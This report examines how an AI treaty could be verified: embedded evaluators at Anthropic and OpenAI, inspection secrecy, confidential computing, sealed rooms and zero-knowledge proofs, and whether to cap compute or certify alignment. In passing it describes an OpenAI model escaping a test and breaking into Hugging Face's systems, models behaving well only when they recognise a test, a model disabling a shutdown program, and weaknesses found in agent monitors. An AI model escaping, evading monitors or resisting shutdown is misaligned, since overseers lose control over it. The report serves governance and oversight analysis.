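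The body would also need to see more than the developer publishes. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had written about its own work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

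### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have worked regularly inside AI companies since October 2026, which gives the best available evidence of how conduct checks might go. Charnock and colleagues describe two short trials that came first. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. In the summer, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating after its models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The investigators could not question the model involved, and they had so much material to examine that they left much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

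Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the incident arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and an inspector who receives only the weights cannot examine those procedures.

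Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and named four evaluators. The table lists the main terms.

| Evaluator | What it may examine | Limits on what it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, with six people in the company's offices | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require redactions of some sensitive material |
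| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, with six people for four months | Redactions of confidential material, and restrictions on what employees tell it |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from success at tasks | Redactions of confidential material |
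| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with their full written reasoning, selected alignment tests and safety case documents, for six weeks | Redactions of non-public material, and no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal activity of models, to monitor and correct training | It will publish findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's first report under the new arrangement at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it might help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose this, and listed what it could and could not discuss. Much of the missing evidence had several plausible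 interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's reading of it, which a rival government would be reluctant to do.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research as saying it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), employees who are not on an approved list may approach the evaluators, but Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. These rules would give an employee who wanted to report misconduct good reason to keep quiet.

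Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary programme but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

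A treaty could adopt the rule that evaluators may report every refusal and explain how it affected their conclusions. It could not let the inspected company choose its inspectors or decide what they see. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also cites METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Inspectors from a rival state would not have that problem, but each company would worry much more about the information they took home.

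### What compliance reveals about a model

Inspectors who confirm that a developer followed a procedure learn only as much about the model's goals as the procedure can reveal. Suppose one new model in ten has unacceptable goals, and every acceptable model passes the required checks. If the checks catch half of the bad models, about 5% of the models that pass are still bad. If the checks catch only one bad model in twenty, the figure is 9.5%, barely below the 10% expected with no checks. In both cases, the developer's records could be complete and genuine, and the inspectors would report full compliance.

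Apollo's work at OpenAI has the same limit. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's specific safety claims, and Apollo will examine four such claims at OpenAI. One is that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, which the training records can help to settle. Another is that thorough testing does not bring out such behaviour. Apollo can check whether the testing was thorough by current standards, but a model that recognises tests could still pass.

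Other duties are worth including in any treaty because they are useful regardless of the model's goals. Guarding a model's weights makes them harder to steal, and reporting a break-in promptly helps its victims. But neither duty would stop a developer from using a misaligned model in its own research.

Defenders of conduct rules can answer that most safety regulation works this way. Charnock and colleagues list nuclear power, banking, and food and drug manufacturing among the industries with on-site inspection. A bank supervisor can check how a bank chooses borrowers and how much money it keeps in reserve, even though the supervisor can't know whether each borrower intends to repay. Proposals for AI borrow from several such systems. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested a body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, while Anthropic's chief executive proposed one like the Federal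 Aviation Administration, according to a Lawfare podcast.

Critics can reply that those regulators know which procedures work because they have seen so many failures, as bank supervisors have. An aviation authority that sees 30 million flights without a certain kind of accident can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in ten million, by the formula used earlier for clean trials. If ten AI companies followed a procedure for five years without a catastrophe, the same formula would rule out only a risk above 6% per company per year, which is far more than any aviation authority would accept per flight.

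Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, accuses developers of backsliding on their safety commitments over the past year and calls for governments to set mandatory standards with penalties. A treaty could supply the authority and the penalties, but its drafters would still have to choose procedures without knowing how well they work.

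Incident reports could help build the missing record, since small failures are much more common than catastrophes and inspectors can learn which procedures would have prevented those failures. But the lessons may not carry over to later models. A monitoring system that caught every misbehaving agent in 2026 might have done so because those agents were bad at hiding what they did.

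## Limiting what an inspection gives away

By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction, but it still obstructed the most intrusive international inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that it was not protecting hidden weapons. Saddam Hussein's government thought the United States would use what the inspectors saw to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never convinced the world that the programmes had ended for good, which contributed to the war of 2003. (The suspicion had some basis, since Iraq planned to restart them once sanctions ended.)

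The access that lets a rival confirm a country's compliance also reveals that country's weaknesses, as Khrushchev feared in 1963. Coe and Vaynman think this problem explains why most states arm without agreed limits, at a cost of $2.7 trillion in 2016.

### Enough access, but not too much

Their argument uses a model with two states, one that could arm in secret and one that monitors it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the first state keeps the deal if

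chance that cheating ends the deal × reward for keeping it ≥ expected gain from cheating − cost of cheating

A secret project ends the deal if inspectors detect it or if it succeeds, since success reveals the new weapon to everyone. Suppose the project has a 20% chance of success and costs 0.5, success is worth 10, and the reward for keeping the deal is 3. To deter cheating, inspectors then need at least a 38% chance of detecting the project. If success is worth 14, they need 71%. A state that expects a lead in AI to be decisive would therefore have to accept much closer inspection than one that expects a small advantage.

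The deal also has to be safe for the state under inspection. If the inspectors' government learns so much that it would do better to attack or start arming, it may break the deal. If this happens once access is good enough for a 50% chance of detection, a deal is possible in the first example but not in the second.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This is the best theoretical reason to work on making inspections more private.

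The historical evidence fits reasonably well. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it could not otherwise trust Germany. The most successful agreements of the period limited only large warships, which spies could count. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, but fear of inspection did not necessarily cause all of it. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. In a later book, Vaynman argues that leadership changes and unrest can lead rivals to accept intensive verification as a calculated risk.

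How much an inspection gives away depends partly on what other secrets the site holds. This is a problem for AI data centres because, as Daley points out, the same cluster of chips may serve customers, researchers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces.

### Better analysis helps spies too

In August 2026, Daley argued that better technology would only partly limit what an AI inspection gives away. A good enough sensor could replace a roomful of inspectors, but software that finds a forbidden training run in the data can also find other things there. Even a series of certificates confirming only that a laboratory stayed within its limit could show how often it runs experiments. A rival could combine the certificates with power readings, satellite images and job advertisements to estimate when the next model is due. It could also store the data and analyse it again in five years with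 better AI.

Daley describes a loop in which a state that fears these inferences provides less data, which leaves its rival less certain of its compliance. Politicians who dislike the treaty cite the uncertainty and demand more access, which makes the first state more afraid. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis makes a given amount of access both more effective at detecting violations and more damaging to the inspected state. Whether a deal becomes easier depends on which effect grows faster, and nobody has measured this for AI.

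Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy. The inspection equipment should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. Daley describes the idea that this would work against a hostile state as conjecture.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, takes almost the opposite approach. It requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, including monitoring data and inspection results, without filtering. Each country can then check the other's compliance for itself, but it also gets any secrets the inspectors happen to pick up.

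### What each inspection exposes

The table ranks inspections roughly from least to most revealing.

| What inspectors receive | What else a rival could learn | Where it is most needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and locations | How much compute the state could mobilise, and where to attack it | All three kinds of limit |
| Power traces | When training runs start and stop, roughly how large they are, and how often equipment fails | Compute caps |
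| Job logs | Which experiments a company runs, in what order, and which secret projects share its chips | Compute caps and limits on research |
| Test access | What the model can and cannot do, and answers that could help to train another model | Capability limits and tests of behaviour |
| Weights | Everything the model can do, since a thief could run a copy | Close examination of a model's goals |
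| Training data and methods | How to build the next model, perhaps with less compute | Close examination of a model's goals, and re-running of training |

This order depends on the details of each inspection. A monthly electricity total reveals much less than a probe that takes ten million readings a second, and a full set of job logs might be more useful to a rival than an afternoon of testing. Still, a state cannot take back the kind of information in the lower rows. It can move its chips after a treaty collapses, but a rival that has learned a training method will keep it.

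Some exposure may be useful. Carlsmith suggests that states might deliberately build approved data centres where the other side could attack them if the treaty broke down. A list of their locations would then help to enforce the treaty.

To check compute use by re-running a sample of training, inspectors need only a small random part of the data, code and weights, and a machine can do the check because it is a fixed calculation. An investigator looking for a model's hidden goal may need all of the weights and training data, and cannot say in advance which part will matter.

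### Approving a rival's next model

Disclosure is an especially serious problem if a treaty allows AI development to continue in steps that each require official approval. Carlsmith calls this "greenlighting". Within one country, it could work much as aviation regulation does. A company would submit a safety case containing its trade secrets to a government body that is not building AI, and whose staff would be forbidden to pass them to competitors. Companies might still resist, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's report suggest, but a government can punish officials who leak.

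An international body would have Chinese and American staff, or staff who might secretly work for either government. Carlsmith expects that if American developers gave it their best methods, the US government would assume that China had them immediately. China would likewise assume that the US had any methods Chinese developers shared. A secret project in either country could then use the methods on any chips it had hidden.

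The earlier formula gives an idea of the damage. If a hidden project has 1% of a paused leader's compute and its methods are a year behind, it needs three years to catch up, assuming the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year. Two of those years make up for its lack of compute and one for its older methods. If a safety case reveals the leader's methods, the project needs only two years, and every later approval could cause another leak.

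States could share all their methods openly, but the leading country would have to give up its lead in methods, even if the treaty later failed. They could also approve nothing and stop, but Carlsmith thinks a treaty with no route to approval would be harder to adopt and would make poor use of the time it gained.

A neutral inspectorate might help, but rivals have rarely used one. *Who Watches?*, an analysis from Uppsala University, covers 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. The parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-party agreements. In agreements with more parties, about half of the mechanisms relied on a body set up by the treaty or on an existing outside organisation. Neutral inspectors might therefore be easier to arrange under a treaty with many members than under one between Washington and Beijing.

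How much a safety case reveals also depends on its argument. A developer can rely mainly on test results to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous, but to argue that a capable model is trustworthy, they would probably have to explain how it was trained.

### Looking at less

The simplest remedy is to keep secrets away from what inspectors need to see. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres separately from other data centres and military sites.

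Inspectors can also agree to look only at what leaves a site. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did a similar job in Utah. The Americans did not need to see how the factory made missiles. The method suits racks of chips quite well, but it is little use for model weights, which fit on a disk small enough to carry in a pocket.

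Power meters that detect tampering are similarly limited. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that they could report a chip's energy use over time but not what it was calculating. This makes them more private but almost useless for learning about a model's goals.

### Confidential computing

With confidential computing, a chip works on data that its owner and operator cannot read. A test of a rival's model might go like this:

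1. Both sides read and approve the test program.
2. The chip loads the program into a protected area and signs a statement identifying it.
3. The developer checks the statement and sends the model in encrypted form. The inspectors send their test questions in the same way.
4. The chip decrypts both inside the protected area, runs the test and releases only the score.

The inspectors never see the weights, and the developer never sees the questions, so it cannot train its next model on them.

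Recent chips already have this feature, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks it can support some kinds of verification today, though it probably wouldn't withstand every state's attacks. The obstacle is again trusting a rival's chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

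The Board's expert estimates range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. They apply to hardware for checks between states, not to every remedy described here.

Even a perfect chip reveals some information through its answers. Two terabytes of weights contain 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so at one yes-or-no answer a second, a spy would need about 500,000 years to extract them. But a page describing a new training method contains only about 25,000 bits, which a spy could extract in seven hours. Limiting the number of answers therefore protects weights much better than ideas, so the parties would also have to restrict which queries the program could run.

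### Sealed rooms and neutral data centres

MIRI's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a way to verify compute without a chip that both sides trust. The inspectors hold only fingerprints of a data centre's traffic and pick some of them to check. The operator then brings the matching data into a sealed room on its own premises.

The inspectors and the operator each have their own computer in the room. Both computers receive the same data, re-run the work and check whether it followed the rules, and a result leaves the room only if their findings match. The inspectors' computer handles secret data but cannot send it out privately, because glass fibre splitters give the operator a copy of every outgoing signal. The operator's equipment also retransmits each signal at a different time, in case its timing carries a hidden message. The only parts both sides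 have to trust are simple optical ones, which they can examine under a microscope.

A rigged computer could still leak one bit by producing a wrong result to block the release. The parties would set a maximum number of such faults and investigate if a computer exceeded it.

The draft design is meant to use off-the-shelf parts and cost less than 10% as much as the hardware being monitored, ideally less than 1%. It is presented for experts to criticise, and it does not settle how to secure the equipment while it is being built and installed.

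On a larger scale, the UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together. It could accommodate long tests, but a developer would have to send its model there and trust the host country never to seize the building. Baker and colleagues list small, jointly secured clusters of this kind among the things still to be built.

### Proofs that reveal only the answer

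A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing why. For example, you might have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend who doubts that they differ. The friend holds them behind their back, secretly swaps them or leaves them alone, and shows them to you again. You say whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and your chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. After twenty correct answers your friend is convinced, but still does not know which ball is red.

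Cryptography can also limit what an inspection of a calculation reveals. A developer publishes a fingerprint of its model's weights, then proves that the model with that fingerprint gave a certain answer, without showing the weights. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) cites working examples for language models, and others that prove how a model was trained. A developer could in principle prove that a declared training run stayed below 10^26 FLOP, but this would not prove that the developer had no other chips.

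As their main result, Chiesa and colleagues prove that no method can check in zero knowledge every claim that depends on an outside judgement, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test. This is true even if the checker has far more time than the original calculation took. The same holds for debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge.

Roughly, the proof uses a table with a row for every possible drug molecule and a column for every laboratory test, filled at random with passes and failures. A company says it knows a molecule that passes every test, and wants to prove this without naming the molecule. A cheat could pick any molecule, pretend it passed, and send exactly the messages an honest company would send if that molecule had passed. The checker can expose the cheat only by looking up the molecule's real results, which requires knowing which molecule it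 is. Any method that reliably catches the cheat will therefore sometimes reveal an honest company's molecule.

Privacy becomes possible again if the laboratory signs its results. The company can then prove that it holds a full set of signed passes without showing them to the checker. But the laboratory sees the molecule, and everyone has to trust it to sign only genuine results and keep its signing key safe.

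### Which remedies reach alignment

Adding up FLOP requires no outside judgement, and some tests of behaviour don't either, such as whether a model disabled the program that was about to shut it down. But someone has to judge whether a model's advice was manipulative or its answer about Taiwan was acceptable. Chiesa and colleagues do not discuss treaties, but their result suggests that such questions would need a judge whom both governments trust and who sees the model's answers. Zero-knowledge proofs might therefore widen the gap between verifying compute and verifying alignment, because they would make the easier checks more private but help less with the harder ones.

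A sealed room could make alignment easier to verify. In the contest to find a model's hidden goal, the teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team without them failed. No government would send those files to a rival, but it might let the rival's software examine them in a room that released only a short verdict. Compute checks would gain less because they can rely more on meters and chip counts.

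It is hard to limit what an investigation of a model's goals reveals, because the investigation rarely follows a fixed plan. An investigator notices something odd, looks for related training data and thinks of a new test. Even if guards wipe the investigator's computer before it leaves the room, the investigator will remember what they saw. Keeping the room private also does not prevent a model from recognising a test and behaving well until the test ends.

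None of these tools is ready yet for a treaty between rivals. More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to work on them (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). David (in Somerville) (2026), who does not claim to be an expert, concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen. A shutdown is at least very private, because an idle chip reveals nothing about anyone's methods.

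An AI inspector might eventually replace the human investigator. It could read the weights and training data, follow its own leads, report a verdict and then be deleted. Scher and Thiergart think this could be especially effective, but only if AI becomes capable and safe enough. The two governments would first have to agree that the inspector's goals were acceptable. They might find that easier with a small, well-studied model, but such an inspector would also be easier for a more capable model to fool.

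## Choosing what the treaty should limit

Some people who study AI treaties think the difference in what inspectors can verify is reason enough for a treaty to limit compute rather than require alignment. Inspectors can count chips and estimate how many they have missed, but they cannot yet tell a model with acceptable goals from one that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

### Limits that leave little to judge

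David Krueger, an AI researcher, makes the broadest version of the argument in *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*. He asks which kind of agreement would be easier to monitor and enforce, leaving politics aside. If a treaty lets AI development continue in approved directions, the United States and China have to agree on which computations to approve, which tests to run and what counts as safe. Krueger calls every step that needs judgement and negotiation "a potential point of failure".

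Krueger thinks the tests would be especially weak. No existing set of tests could show that an AI will not "go rogue", and a developer can design a model to fool any particular test. Each government would also prefer the tests on which its own models did best. The two governments could require every model to pass both sides' tests, but he suspects that fooling the other side's tests, even without seeing them, might be easier than writing tests that nobody could fool.

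Krueger also worries that an agreement could collapse quickly. A state with plenty of approved AI chips can withdraw and then use them as it likes. It might train a stronger model in months or adapt an existing one in days. Krueger would therefore dismantle the industry that makes AI chips, so that rebuilding it would take years and other states would have time to negotiate.

Krueger sees three coherent positions: no international agreement can slow AI appreciably, both a halt and subtler rules would work, or only a halt would work. He thinks the third is most likely correct. He rejects the common view that a halt is too hard to enforce and that governments should therefore regulate AI in some other way.

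Anthony Aguirre's *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, separates what governments must forbid, mainly a runaway development of superintelligence, from what they can manage. Limits that must hold between rivals should be hard and "as unambiguous as possible", and Aguirre thinks compute makes such limits possible. He proposes starting limits of 10^27 FLOP for all the computation behind any model's output and 10^20 FLOP per second for running the model, about the full speed of 100,000 H100s.

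MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, rejects government licensing as an alternative to a ban because nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. Without that knowledge, officials have no sound basis for certifying a model as safe. MIRI grants that bans are not usually the best way to deal with a dangerous technology, but considers even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable.

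Setting a cap still takes some judgement. Aguirre's limit, for example, is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. But the parties choose the number when they sign or revise the treaty, so inspectors don't have to make a new judgement about each model. MIRI's ban on research fits Krueger's principle less well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 mechanisms for checking such a ban, but does not define where forbidden research begins. Treaty drafters would have to decide that, and inspectors would have to apply their definition to each project.

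### Mixing counts with judgement

David Manheim largely agrees with Krueger about stopping AI but thinks that contrasting it with regulation creates an unnecessary conflict. In *Treaties, Regulations and Research Can Be Complements*, he argues that different risks need different tools. National law can deal with fraud or discrimination by AI systems, but only an agreement between states can deal with a race between great powers. Research can supply the measurements and definitions that both need, and regulation can make companies use them. Krueger replied that he had not meant to set stopping and regulation against each other. He thinks stopping is probably a precondition for any regulation that would slow AI significantly, because countries could then regulate without fear of falling behind.

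Krueger and Manheim disagree less than Krueger's title suggests. But Manheim thinks research can supply better definitions, and if he is right, a clause that is too vague to verify today might become usable while the treaty is in force.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which any model above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits, and public AI safety institutes could have its development paused if they judged the risk unacceptable. Inspectors could check fairly well whether a developer had crossed the threshold. But the institutes would probably have to accept each other's verdicts on risk, since a government may not let foreigners examine a model's weights. The US government would then have to trust a Chinese institute's verdict on a Chinese model, because the compute count would show only that the model had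 to be audited.

Such a treaty must also settle who bears the burden of proof. After an inconclusive audit, a model could go ahead if the institutes had to show that it was dangerous, but not if the developer had to show that it was safe. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to be convinced that the risk is acceptable, which puts most of the burden on the developer. They also quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Because tests of a model's goals are so weak, most audits of very capable models would be inconclusive, and the treaty would in practice work much like a cap.

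### When may the cap be lifted?

Few supporters of a cap want it to be permanent, so the treaty needs a condition for lifting it. MIRI suggests several, including a field of alignment research that has been solving problems for years and an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. Inspectors cannot count either of these, so a treaty based on compute still depends on an assessment of alignment, though at a later date.

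Supporters of a cap can reply that the later date is an advantage because the science should be better by then. The parties would also be judging whether a method works in general, which their scientists could discuss largely in public. An alignment certificate requires them to judge a rival's secret model, probably while its developer is impatient to use it. If they cannot agree on lifting a cap, it stays in force. But once they lift it, each side has to check that the other's developers are using the approved method properly, which brings back the difficult inspections, this time of more capable models.

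Waiting also carries risks. Carlsmith puts the average risk of death at about 0.75% a year, and assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of some other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, that ends humanity's long-term prospects. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks entirely, another year's delay would need to reduce the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points to be worthwhile. Carlsmith thinks alignment research could easily achieve that reduction for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

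On this view, the parties need to know both how large the risk is and how fast it is falling. They would have to detect a change of about one percentage point a year in something nobody can measure. MIRI's draft cites Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe and Dario Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25%. If governments cannot agree on the risk to within ten points, they are unlikely to agree that the last year of research reduced it by one point.

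The benefit of a pause also depends on what each country does afterwards. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a two-year joint pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind, with both continuing safety research. If the danger from both programmes ends when the first of them reaches AI that surpasses human experts in every field, the chance of catastrophe is 7%. If the other country carries on to the same point using its own less careful methods, the chance is 79%. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, but they show why the conditions for lifting a pause have to cover the less careful country as well as the leader.

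### Whether compute measures the right thing

Aguirre concedes that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. Algorithmic progress weakens the link between compute and capability, and two equally capable models can differ in danger if one has worse goals or a more reckless owner. An alignment certificate would address a model's goals directly.

Aguirre therefore treats the cap as a backstop. Below it, governments would license the more capable models on the basis of safety cases, and would impose the strictest liability on developers of systems that combine high capability, broad competence and autonomy. National regulators, who can compel their own companies to answer questions, would initially make most of the difficult judgements, and a rival country would need to verify only the compute. This division works as long as nothing below the cap is dangerous enough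 to threaten other countries. Aguirre accepts that better algorithms may eventually make the cap irrelevant.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes three dangers of a race to superintelligence: war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and an extreme concentration of power in the state that wins. An alignment certificate deals mainly with loss of control, and it could make war more likely. If one country is about to get a machine that can defeat its rival's nuclear deterrent, and inspectors certify that the machine will do exactly what its owners want, the rival has a stronger reason to bomb the data centre first. A compute cap crudely reduces all three dangers, as long as building such a machine takes more compute than the cap allows.

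### Whether a state would cheat against itself

A state that builds a misaligned superintelligence endangers itself, unlike one that secretly tests nuclear weapons, which mainly endangers other people. A treaty on superintelligence might therefore work with weaker checks than ordinary arms control requires, including the weak checks available for alignment.

In Carlsmith's example with two countries, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first and 60% if the other does. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%, and the resulting world order is somewhere between what the two countries would have imposed.

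To see when restraint pays, let extinction be worth 0 to your government and a surviving world under its own leadership be worth 1. Let *v* be the value it puts on a surviving world under its rival's leadership, and assume that the shared world is worth the average of the two. Then:

value of rushing alone = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

value if neither rushes = 0.9 × (1 + *v*) ÷ 2

If your government expects its rival to show restraint, it does better to do the same whenever *v* is above about 0.11, meaning that it values a world led by its rival at more than about a ninth of a world it led itself. It would then keep the deal without any inspections. But if it expects the rival to rush, it does better to rush too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, which differs from a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

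Katzke and Futerman similarly conclude that informed, rational states that put survival first would race only if they believed others would. Verification then has to reassure them, but it does not need to be perfect. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also finds that a perceived 10% chance of catastrophe could be enough to sustain an agreement. It assumes that winning is worth about 1.5 times the existing balance of power and that the first state to defect has at most a 75% chance of winning. A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, defecting is worth 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.125 times the existing balance, and an 11% risk of catastrophe cancels the gain.

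But governments act on the risks they believe in, and Carlsmith warns that their beliefs may be false. Suppose the true risks are the same as before, but your government thinks the chance of extinction is 10% if it builds first and 5% if neither side rushes. It now values rushing alone at 0.9, so it will keep the deal only if *v* is above about 0.89, meaning it thinks its rival's leadership would be almost as good as its own.

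Such a belief would be understandable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma because losing to a rival is an immediate threat, while misalignment is a future one. The country's security then depends on its lead over its rival, and any time spent on safety reduces that lead. Government scientists may also be more confident in their own model than outsiders would be, especially if they have spent several years building it.

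Self-interest also doesn't prevent honest mistakes. A government that knows its model's goals are bad has little reason to lie about them. But a developer that has been fooled by its own model will submit it for a certificate in good faith, and the model will pass weak tests. The self-interest argument is therefore a better reason for inspectors to worry less about deliberate fraud than for them to rely on weak tests of alignment.

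Gan's model suggests that a treaty can manage with weak checks on chips even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the main example, an undetected secret advance is worth 3.2 to the cheat, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5, and an open race is worth 1. If inspectors expose the cheat in time, the race resumes. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating is therefore

(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1) ≈ 32%

The figure is low because a state that cheats risks losing much more than it hopes to gain. But if a state cheats anyway, it has a 68% chance of getting away with it. That might satisfy a negotiator who trusts the other government to weigh gains and losses as in the model, but not one who thinks that government might underestimate the risk.

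### The price of a cap

A cap blocks useful AI as well as dangerous AI. MIRI admits that its draft would do this, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead in AI. The draft's exemptions for existing models and specialised systems would reduce the loss of useful AI. Carlsmith adds that a halt might concentrate power in whoever enforces it, or give authoritarian countries time to catch up.

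The more benefits a treaty makes countries give up, the less reason they have to keep it. Suppose the cap in Gan's example also deprives each country of benefits worth 0.5. Keeping the agreement is then worth 2 instead of 2.5, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 32% to 55%. Each country also has less reason to pay for inspections, because its gain over an open race falls from 1.5 to 1. An alignment certificate would let countries enjoy the benefits of any model that passed, so they would have less to gain by cheating.

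Cheating also becomes more dangerous as Gan's pause goes on, because countries keep installing chips. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the paused leader. After one year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Inspectors therefore have to find the secret work sooner, which costs more, and after about 19 months the cost exceeds what either country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this period to about 32 months. Limiting new chips should extend it too, which is a reason to cap the number of chips as well as the size of training runs.

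Supporters of a cap can answer that the certificate makes cheating easier in another way. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests asking which type of agreement least increases the first defector's chance of winning. Under a certificate, a state that defects may already have the latest model and a full data centre, and only have to stop waiting for approval. Under a low cap, it first has to gather chips and train a better model while inspectors try to detect the violation. Defecting from a cap therefore brings a larger advantage but takes longer. How much the extra time helps depends on how quickly other states can respond.

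How the losses are distributed also matters. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. A cap that freezes both countries at their current levels would do that. If the treaty lets China catch up, the United States loses its lead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recommends sharing the gains from advanced AI so that coming second is less disastrous.

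A less demanding agreement would let the United States and China make training runs as large as they liked, provided the runs were declared and monitored. Daley proposes this and calls it "a weaker bargain than a capability cap". Neither country would give up any benefits. Each would be less likely to be surprised, and so less likely to need an expensive emergency programme to catch up.

Both countries would want Daley's bargain only if they expected development to continue and thought a small lead would not become a lasting monopoly. If a large enough lead could be decisive, the country behind might welcome the warning, but the leader would have no reason to give it. The warning could also be dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a country that learns its rival is close to success and deploys its own unsafe system in self-defence. The bargain would be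 much easier to verify than a certificate, but it does not limit anything.

### A worked comparison

Suppose negotiators have to choose between a compute cap and an alignment certificate, and want whichever is less likely to end in serious harm. All the numbers below are invented. For either rule:

total chance of harm = (chance the check fails × harm if it fails) + (chance it works × harm if it works)

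Verification of the cap fails if someone exceeds the limit undetected. Suppose there is a 10% chance of this, and a 30% chance of serious harm if it happens. If everyone complies, there is still a 5% chance of harm, because a permitted model may be dangerous.

The certificate check fails if assessors wrongly pass a model. Suppose the chance of this is 30%, three times the cap's failure rate, and a failure again carries a 30% chance of harm. If they correctly pass the model, the chance of harm is only 1%, because they have examined its goals directly.

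| Rule | Chance the check fails | Harm if it fails | Harm if it works | Total chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | 10% | 30% | 5% | 7.5% |
| Alignment certificate | 30% | 30% | 1% | 9.7% |
| Compute cap, after training methods improve | 10% | 30% | 12% | 13.8% |

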